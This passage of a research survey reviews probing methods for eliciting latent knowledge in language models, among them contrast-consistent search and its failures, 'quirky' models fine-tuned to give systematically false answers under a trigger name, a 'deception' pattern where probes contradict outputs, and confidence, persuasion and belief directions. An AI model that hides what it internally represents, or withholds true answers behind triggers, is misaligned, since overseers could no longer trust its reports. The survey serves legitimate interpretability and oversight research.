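φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns each result into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). Training looks for the θ and b that give the lowest average of this loss over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The first term of the loss is the squared difference between 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Without the second term, a probe that assigned 0.5 to every answer would have a loss of zero instead of 0.25. Burns and colleagues choose the answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here and so a "Yes".

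The loss doesn't indicate which end of the direction is "true". A probe that assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong answer has zero loss, and so does a probe that assigns the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, which uses a little information from the labels. They also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

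Across ten datasets and five models of that period, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after correction for any general bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. A more relevant test for latent knowledge put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The probe was evidently using information that the misleading context had not changed.

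### Any consistent opinion will do

The trouble is that opinions are consistent too. Suppose the prompt also includes the answers of a character called Alice:

| Question | Correct answer | Typical reader's answer | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the seasons come from changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun? | No | Yes | No |
| Does Venus take longer to spin once than to go round the Sun? | Yes | No | Yes |

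If a probe assigns 1 to Alice's answer and 0 to the opposite answer, its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0 when she answers "Yes" and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0 when she answers "No". A probe that does the same with the typical reader's answers, or with the correct answers, also has zero loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this holds for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, including a random one. They also proved that any CCS probe, however imperfect, has a counterpart that produces any chosen set of verdicts with exactly the same loss. To build it, take each question on which the original verdict differs from the chosen one and replace both probabilities p with 1 − p. (This second proof uses a corrected loss that treats p and 1 − p alike, as the original did not.)

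The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Both depend on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues inserted distracting ones. They took positive and negative film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 50 random starting points. With the extra words, CCS classified the reviews with about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the inserted word with 100 per cent accuracy.

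Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, also picked up the inserted word. A standard clustering method did too. Both methods had classified the reviews accurately before the words were added.

A more realistic version introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review and then asked for the model's own. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review, and this time CCS gave this result consistently across starting points. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

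Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with either "positive" or "negative", so a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two words match. Their next experiment makes that explanation less likely. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so there was no word to match. Even so, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

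### Credibility in miniature

Alice's opinion is a simple example of what a reader finds credible. A probe can track which statements she accepts without tracking which are true. The human simulator likewise tracks what the person watching the video would believe rather than what is true. Both sets of judgements are coherent and agree with the truth on easy questions.

Adding more logical rules would therefore solve only part of the problem. A rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than "A" would exclude random words, but a reader who confidently believes the wrong account of the seasons can still reason correctly from it. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have this problem too, since representing the beliefs of many kinds of people helps a model predict what they write. They disagree with Burns's suggestion that truth-like features would be few enough to list and check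 one by one, and mention political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people as possible sources of such features. How many of these a given model represents is an empirical question, but even with a short list, the researcher would need some evidence from outside the model to choose between them.

### Label-free methods since 2023

Later work explains why CCS often succeeds anyway. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn and retrained the probes on Llama-2-7B:

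| Dataset | Full loss | Without consistency | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which was meant to pick out truth, made little difference on two of these datasets. The confidence term mattered more because it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS makes similar predictions to PCA, which doesn't use logical consistency. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search with a direct calculation, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The calculation still can't show whose judgements the direction represents.

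Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and had the model label a whole dataset itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the others, which tends to happen when all the labels follow one concept. Labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true would be a contradiction. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels it found. For checking solutions to school maths problems, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it worked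 as well for the 70-billion-parameter model but moderately worse for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because many of the benchmark's wrong answers are popular, so labelling by popularity should do badly. It isn't decisive, because "sounds like a well-known myth" is also a coherent concept and would fit many of the same labels. The method also depends on the right concept already being salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

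In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the Alice test with more methods and newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They gave the 8B model pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions and added a distracting feature to one of each pair at random: extra punctuation, a change of tense or a character's agreement. Performance fell most for the most prominent features, and the character's agreement was the most prominent.

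They also used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. These included probes trained with correct labels on easy number comparisons, so a small supply of trusted labels didn't solve the problem. No method worked reliably when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when some claims were matters of political values with no factual answer. Combining several methods helped only partly.

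### Models with planted errors

To test whether a probe finds knowledge that a model isn't reporting, researchers need to know what the model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) arranged this by training models to make specific errors. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 24 + 31 = 65 true and 24 + 31 = 55 false.

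Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. This recreates the ambiguity between translator and simulator, because a probe could learn either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC near 1 there means that the probe follows the truth, and one near 0 means that it follows the output. They summarised the results as the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

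share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

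The choice of layer made a large difference. On prompts with Bob's name, probes on middle layers usually kept following the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts. Choosing the layer this way requires no examples of Bob's errors.

CCS recovered 54 per cent in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the prompts without labels, as its designers intended. Prompt wording also mattered. In Mistral 7B, the average across probing methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when the prompts came in many different styles, and rose back to 61 per cent when each of those prompts ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

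### What planted errors can show

A quirky model certainly has the correct answer available on the questions it gets right as Alice. The experiments therefore show that a model can give systematically false answers while its middle layers still represent the true ones in a form a linear probe can read. They are also useful for exposing weak methods, because there is little reason to rely on a probe elsewhere if it can't find the truth where researchers know it is present.

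Success with quirky models is harder to generalise from, because training pushed every one of them to keep computing the correct answer, which it had to give whenever the prompt mentioned Alice. Learning a misconception from ordinary text may not create the same pressure. A model might store the correct explanation of the seasons alongside the popular one, or only the popular one, in which case a probe would have no correct explanation to find.

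How researchers plant the error also seems to matter. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the harder test, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76 per cent with LoRA to 69 per cent with full fine-tuning, though the latter was tested on a slightly smaller set of models. An error learned throughout pretraining could be more deeply embedded than one planted by either method.

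Most of Bob's rules also produce answers that few people would find convincing. The main exception is the dataset on regional capitals, where he assumes that the largest city is the capital, a mistake people make. The models had trouble learning this rule, and the gap between the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) was too small to measure recovery reliably. The dataset closest to a popular misconception therefore provides almost no evidence about whether probes can recover the truth despite such a misconception.

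### Disagreement without a hidden belief

When a probe gets a question right and the model's output gets it wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer and withheld it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such cases in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and distinguished three patterns:

- *Confabulation:* the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give the wrong answer a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives the right one 0.55.
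- *Heterogeneity:* the probe does better on some kinds of question and the model's output on others.
- *"Deception":* the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks, because the pattern alone is not evidence of an intention to deceive.

Only the last of these looks like a hidden belief, and it was rare on two of their three datasets. These were the percentages correct for GPT-J:

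| | BoolQ (general questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. On SciQ, averaging the probe's prediction with the model's output raised accuracy by almost two points. The output evidently draws on some information that the probe misses, because adding it shouldn't help if it were just a distorted version of what the probe reads.

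The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. Some of what looked like hidden knowledge probably came from the probes' training on the task.

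CREAK was the exception, with a significant number of confident contradictions in which the probe was right. But the probe also made many errors there, and the model's own answers were only 50.4 per cent correct, about chance for a two-way choice. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset and thought a better one could change the CREAK results substantially. The model may have answered badly because of the prompt's wording rather than because it was concealing knowledge. Asking about the same fact in many ways, as Smolin and Wilder did with their 16 prompts, would help to distinguish these explanations.

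## Internal signals of stated confidence

When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, it helps to know how sure the model claimed to be. Sounding sure is also the best-measured part of sounding credible, because a model will give a numerical confidence if asked, while measuring persuasiveness requires a reader.

### Right, uncertain and sure

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, with these invented results:

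| Question | Ten answers | Share right | Spread of answers | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, every time | 100% | 0 bits | "Paris." |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, every time | 0% | 0 bits | "Sydney." |
| Who designed a certain small town's library? | Five names, twice each | 20% | 2.3 bits | "It was Hallam." |

The spread is the semantic entropy of the answers. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and compute

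H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. In the third row the model is guessing but doesn't sound like it, and the entropy gives that away. It gives nothing away in the second row, where the model repeats a popular error with perfect consistency. That is the row that matters most for telling truth from credibility, and no measure of uncertainty will catch it.

A measure of uncertainty that takes less computation is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Researchers usually rescale it so that about 70 per cent of the answers with a probability of 0.7 are right. Stated confidence can be a number, a phrase such as "almost certain", or the tone of the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, although most benchmarks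 use a single prompt.

### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty through a listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim, U is what the speaker says and C is the question. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" convinces a listener less than "Bournemouth" does, so the hedged answer scores higher. This comes close to a definition of credibility, but it covers only the effect of the wording. Another language model acted as the listener and scored each answer.

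To find a direction for how hesitantly a model answers, Ji and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions and selected the questions with the most hesitant and most assertive answers. They then subtracted one group's mean activation at the last token of the question from the other's. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the directions from three different question sets were closely aligned from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. Because the activation is taken before the model has written anything, it can be used to predict how hesitant the answer will be, but not to distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question.

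Verbal uncertainty correlated only loosely with semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on the question set TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals probably explain part of the low PopQA figure. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times to the same question has high verbal uncertainty but zero semantic entropy, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 per cent of the PopQA questions. The 70-billion-parameter version refused less, and its correlations on the same three sets were 0.71, 0.49 and 0.59.

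The mismatch helps detect hallucinations, meaning wrong answers that the model gives instead of declining. High entropy suggests that an answer is a guess, which the model may either state assertively or hedge. Combining measures of entropy and hedging raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations in the 8B model from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, from 0.65 to 0.66 on NQ-Open and from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA. The gain is small except on PopQA, and some of it may come from recognising refusals, which Ji and colleagues counted as non-hallucinations.

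They then steered each suspect answer towards hesitancy, with a push proportional to the gap between its entropy and its verbal uncertainty. Across four models this cut confident errors by about 30 per cent in relative terms. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
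| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. Pushing in a random direction also helped. On TriviaQA, it reduced confident errors from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, close to the 19.0 per cent reached with the real direction. On NQ-Open, the real direction reduced them from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, while a random one reduced them only to 35.2 per cent.

### Stated confidence and accuracy in separate directions

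Comparing stated confidence with accuracy is more direct, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times, with a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and recorded how often they were right. With a second prompt, they had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes accounted for up to 55 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new questions (an R² of 0.55) and 85 per cent of the variation in ratings. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer.

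That near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Two noisy directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, and regression adjusts a probe's weights to cancel signals that interfere with predicting its target. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of regression, with the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity in the same model reached 0.26.

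Their removal test is more convincing. They deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its R². Deleting the ten best directions for confidence left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96 per cent. Deleting either property's own ten directions reduced its probe to about zero. So the ratings depend very little on what the accuracy probe detected, although the accuracy probe depends somewhat on the confidence directions.

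To find a steering direction, Miao and Ungar collected confidence ratings under 11 versions of the prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain of its mathematical abilities, and several others urged caution. They subtracted low-confidence activations from high-confidence ones for the same question. The model's accuracy on that question is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so the resulting direction is designed to exclude accuracy. It may partly represent obedience to an instruction to be cautious. On maths problems, steering along it could lower Mistral-7B's average rating to 23 or raise it to 99, compared with 65 without steering. Preference tuning tends to raise stated confidence, but directions from base models still moved the ratings of the matching chat models.

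Steering Mistral's confidence rating for each question towards the accuracy probe's prediction cut the model's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models already contain this information but don't report it. That conclusion goes a little far, because the probe learned from thousands of graded attempts which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and the model never received those grades. Some of what the probe detects could be the question's difficulty.

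They also report what they call a reasoning contamination effect. When the model was prompted to both rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions fell to −0.63. But the rating comes first in the printed prompt, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so reasoning can hardly have caused the change. Changing the instruction was enough to reverse the relationship, perhaps because the model gave higher ratings to the questions it was worse at. That would make the two directions, each a difference of averages, point in opposite ways. Steering confidence while the model rated and solved together also made its answers less accurate.

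### A judgement formed after the answer

Those activations all come from before the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens afterwards, mainly in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might do so earlier.

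To find out, they swapped activations at the line break between questions. Using the activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had no such directional effect. Nothing before the line break indicated that a rating would follow, so the model had assessed its answer unprompted. Swaps at the line break worked best around layer 26, while swaps at the position where the model gives its rating worked best in later layers. This is the expected order if the model stores the assessment and retrieves it later.

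The assessment reflects more than fluency. The activation at the line break explained 38 per cent of the variation in confidence ratings, compared with 10 per cent for the probabilities of the answer's words. Hesitant wording cannot account for the assessment, because none of the answers contained any. Intervening just before the answer did not change the rating.

Two related results also favour the later position. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for confidence were better calibrated after the model had solved a problem than before, and that they outperformed the model's stated confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for whether the model would later endorse its answer was almost perpendicular to a probe for how reliably it could recall the fact (a cosine of 0.007). Adding the endorsement probe to stated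 confidence and the other outward measures slightly raised the AUROC for predicting whether a second attempt would be correct, from 0.915 to 0.934.

### Readiness to commit

An assessment of this kind could influence what a model does without tracking the truth well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on difficult factual questions with four options. A probe on activations at the last token before the answer predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the model's own answer probabilities (0.62). The same activations explained 39 per cent of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in its answer probabilities.

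In the next experiment, the model could abstain. A steering direction was built from trials where the model strongly or weakly preferred its chosen option to abstaining. All of these trials had correct answers, so the two groups did not differ in correctness. Steering from one extreme to the other lowered the abstention rate from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent, a small change given how many more it attempted. The model's behaviour depends heavily on this signal, even though the signal is a poor indicator of whether its answers to factual questions, such as who won a prize in 2010, are correct.

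In a follow-up, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer and rate their confidence, and only later whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The measure of interest was

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

For stated confidence the gap averaged 0.16. For answer probabilities it was about zero.

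If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its confidence ratings will predict its decisions better than they predict whether its answers are correct, even if the ratings are honest but noisy estimates of correctness. That gap alone therefore doesn't prove much. To test for more than noise, Kumaran took the four models that answer without written reasoning and subtracted from each rating whatever the answer probability could predict. If the rating were only a noisy estimate of the same evidence, nothing useful should remain. The remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

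The activations showed the same result more clearly. At the first token after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, before any mention of withholding, one probe predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer, and another predicted whether the answer was correct. Their AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.66, respectively, and their directions were perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53.

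In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal representation of stated confidence overlaps with that of answer probability. The direction separating high from low confidence ratings had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 with the direction separating high from low answer probabilities in Gemma 4, and of about 0.80 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, steering along only the part of the confidence direction not shared with the probability direction still changed how often the model withheld its answer.

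It is also unclear what "commitment" adds to "belief". A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer will rate it highly and stand by it, so the rating will match the model's decision but not the truth. In the data, this looks the same as a rating that has nothing to do with belief. Subtracting the answer probability removes belief only to the extent that the probability captures it, and it often doesn't in models that reason at length before answering. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of seven comparisons. The safest conclusion seems to be that stated confidence follows the model's verdict on its own answer, which is often wrong on hard questions.

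### A correctness probe that follows the kept answer

Even a probe trained on correctness can end up following the model's verdict. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted one to the first answers that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B gave to 200 trivia questions, reading its last layer across the words of the answer. He then froze the probe and watched its score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the user replied:

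| User's reply | What the model did | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | Stayed wrong | +0.38 |
| Supplies the correct answer | Switched to it | +0.64 |
| Pushes a wrong answer | Abandoned a correct one | −0.35 |

The last two rows show what a truth probe should do, but the first does not, because repeating an error doesn't make it truer. Tran's explanation is that the score tracks whichever answer the model keeps.

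The table somewhat overstates the effect because the probe was trained on these same questions, so its scores for wrong answers started close to 0 and had little room to fall. On questions outside its training set, the score for repeated errors still rose by 0.32, more than with any probe trained on shuffled labels. In Llama-3-8B, the rise was smaller, at 0.20. In four other models, the effect did not replicate on unseen questions, and in three of them the score fell when the user asked again. There was also no steering experiment, so the evidence is a correlation in one model with some support from a second.

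After the user pushed a wrong answer, the held-out probe's AUROC for correctness dropped from 0.848 to 0.649, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a probe running during a conversation. When the model was asked whether its current answer was true, the probability it assigned to "true" predicted correctness as well as before (AUROC 0.852, then 0.862). The model evidently still had information that distinguished many of its correct answers from its wrong ones, but the probe captured it less well. When the user merely asked again, the model's stated confidence fell while the probe's score rose, so the two can't both be measuring a single internal level of confidence.

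### How far the studies conflict

Whether models have more information about their accuracy than they express depends on how well a probe can detect correctness, and probe scores vary widely. The highest scores are in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models TruthfulQA questions with a right or wrong answer already attached.

| Study | Model | Answers judged | Position read | Score for correctness |
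|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Its own, over 50 attempts | End of the prompt | R² 0.55 |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on abstention | Gemma 3 27B | Its own, from four options | Just before the answer | AUROC 0.59 |
| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B | Its own, from four options | Just after the answer | AUROC 0.66 |
| Tran | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Its own, in free text | Across the answer | AUROC 0.85 |
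| Cho and colleagues | 11 models | Supplied by the researchers | End of the answer | AUROC 0.80–0.97 |

Differences between the tasks could explain much of this spread. Miao and Ungar's probe predicts how often a model gets a question right, so it can do well by recognising hard questions. The Gemma probes have to judge one particular answer about an obscure fact. If the model never learned that fact, there is little for the probes to detect.

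Errors should also be harder to detect when the model chose the answer itself than when the answer was supplied. A model tends to pick the option its internal signals favour, so its errors are mostly cases where those signals are wrong. Supplied answers include many errors the model would never have made, and those should be easier to detect.

Cho and colleagues' scores also depend on the dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, so part of what they had learned was specific to TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models. On ordinary questions, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, which features popular misconceptions, where asking scored 0.48 and reading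 the activations scored 0.93. An internal truth signal would be most valuable in cases like this, but a signal for well-known myths could again produce the same result.

The studies mostly agree that stated confidence is easy to decode and steer, and that correctness accounts for little of it. They disagree about how much information models have about their own accuracy. Miao and Ungar describe models that have good information about their accuracy but don't use it. Kumaran and colleagues found no more information about correctness in Gemma 3 just before the answer than the answer probabilities already gave. Both findings could be right for the models and questions studied. Running both analyses on one model, with the same questions and at the same positions, would show whether they really conflict.

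## Internal signals of persuasion and of readers' beliefs

Whether people accept a claim depends on the arguments, the source and their existing opinions, as well as how sure the speaker sounds. A model could represent "this will convince the reader" in two ways. It could recognise features of persuasive text, such as a vivid example or an appeal to an expert, and make the same estimate for every reader. Or it could represent what a particular reader knows and wants, and combine that with the text.

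Researchers can test whether an internal signal tracks what a particular reader would believe or only how a claim is worded by keeping the claim the same and changing the reader described in the prompt. For example, the claim could be that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun, and the reader could be a ten-year-old or an astronomer. A signal that takes the reader into account should be lower for the astronomer, who would know the claim is false, while a signal that responds only to wording should stay the same.

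### Watching other people persuade

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. One probe predicted whether persuasion succeeded. Others predicted the listener's personality traits or classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class.

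They also tested the probes on two other sets of conversations. DailyPersuasion contains dialogues of about ten turns between GPT-based agents. PersuasionForGood contains dialogues of about 20 turns between two people, one of whom asks the other to donate to charity. After each turn, the probe made a prediction from the conversation so far. On DailyPersuasion, the success probe did poorly until the last few turns and reached an AUROC of 1 at the second-to-last turn. On PersuasionForGood, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, then got worse even though it had more of the conversation to use.

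The listener speaks in turns 8, 10 and 12, and typically announces there whether they will donate. The probe therefore seems to detect agreement rather than the persuasiveness of an argument. In one conversation, its score dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose at "Have a nice day!" A better test of whether the model predicts an argument's effect would use only the persuader's message, before the listener replies.

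Asking Llama whether the listener had been persuaded worked about as well as using the probe, and the two peaked at roughly the same turns. For strategy, the probe's answers were closer than Llama's to those of GPT-4.1 nano, a stronger model. That is a weak standard, because even GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly on which strategy a message used (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Neither method was consistently better on personality. The probes' clearest advantage is speed, since they reuse activations the model has already computed.

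In all these experiments, Llama was an observer reading finished transcripts. An appeal was labeled successful if the listener donated, whether or not its claims about the charity were accurate, so the labels did not vary truth independently of persuasion. The results therefore can't show whether a persuasion direction differs from a truth direction.

### Trusted reviews and trusted newspapers

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used 1,400 people's accounts of things they had bought, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the units in a layer that move information between tokens. The best probe in each model classified 61.8 to 66.9 per cent of the texts correctly, depending on the model.

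These scores probably overstate the probes' accuracy, because each comes from the best of many hundreds. The test set held 280 texts, so if high and low ratings were equally common and every probe were guessing, the best of a thousand would still score about 60 per cent. Llama and Mistral probably have a weak signal, while Qwen's 61.8 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance. Yeo and colleagues found trustworthiness at least as easy to decode from the residual stream, where there are far fewer probes to choose from, which supports the existence of a real signal. But nobody checked whether the reviews were true, so a signal for trustworthiness could partly be a signal for honesty.

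To vary credibility, Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, turned six neutral news articles into screenshots and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". When only "Yes" and "No" were counted as answers, the probability of "Yes" ranged from 99.8 per cent for *The New York Times* to 1 per cent for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings.

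A probe that sorted the outlets into reputable and disreputable scored perfectly even at the first layer, but there were so few outlets that it could have learned their names. Liao and Cao therefore trained another probe to predict the strength of the model's verdict and tested it on outlets left out of training. At layer 19, it explained 79 per cent of the variation in verdict strength. Copying activations from the model's run on one screenshot into its run on another also began to change the verdict at that layer.

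They describe the newspaper's identity as overriding the evidence in the article. That seems too strong, because the question was about the source, and a newspaper's name is good evidence about that. The model was also giving its own judgement, not predicting what readers would believe. Still, its credibility judgement changed a lot while every claim in the article stayed the same.

### What a character believes

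Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories to separate what is true from what a character believes. For example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't.

| Statement | Noor saw the swap | Noor didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk. | True, and she believes it | True, but she doesn't believe it |
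| The pitcher contains oat milk. | False, and she doesn't believe it | False, but she believes it |

Truth and belief are uncorrelated across the four cells. Neither the statement nor the version of the story is enough by itself to determine what Noor believes. If an activation represented the statement and the version only separately, a linear probe for her belief would do no better than chance, so a successful probe suggests that the model has combined them. In Mistral-7B, a chat model from 2023, probes on many attention heads predicted what was true in the story. Probes for the character's belief were near chance on most heads, but exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a small group in the middle layers.

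Steering these heads towards "Noor believes this" made almost no difference to the model's answers. A direction for statements that Noor believes and that are false worked much better. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | DeepSeek-7B before | DeepSeek-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character has a false belief | 33 | 66 | 47 | 74 |
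| Character has a true belief | 95 | 85 | 73 | 63 |
| Both versions of a story correct | 31 | 58 | 37 | 38 |

Mistral improved overall. DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and it barely got both versions right more often than before. Steering seems mainly to have changed which kind of answer DeepSeek favoured, without improving its ability to tell who believed what.

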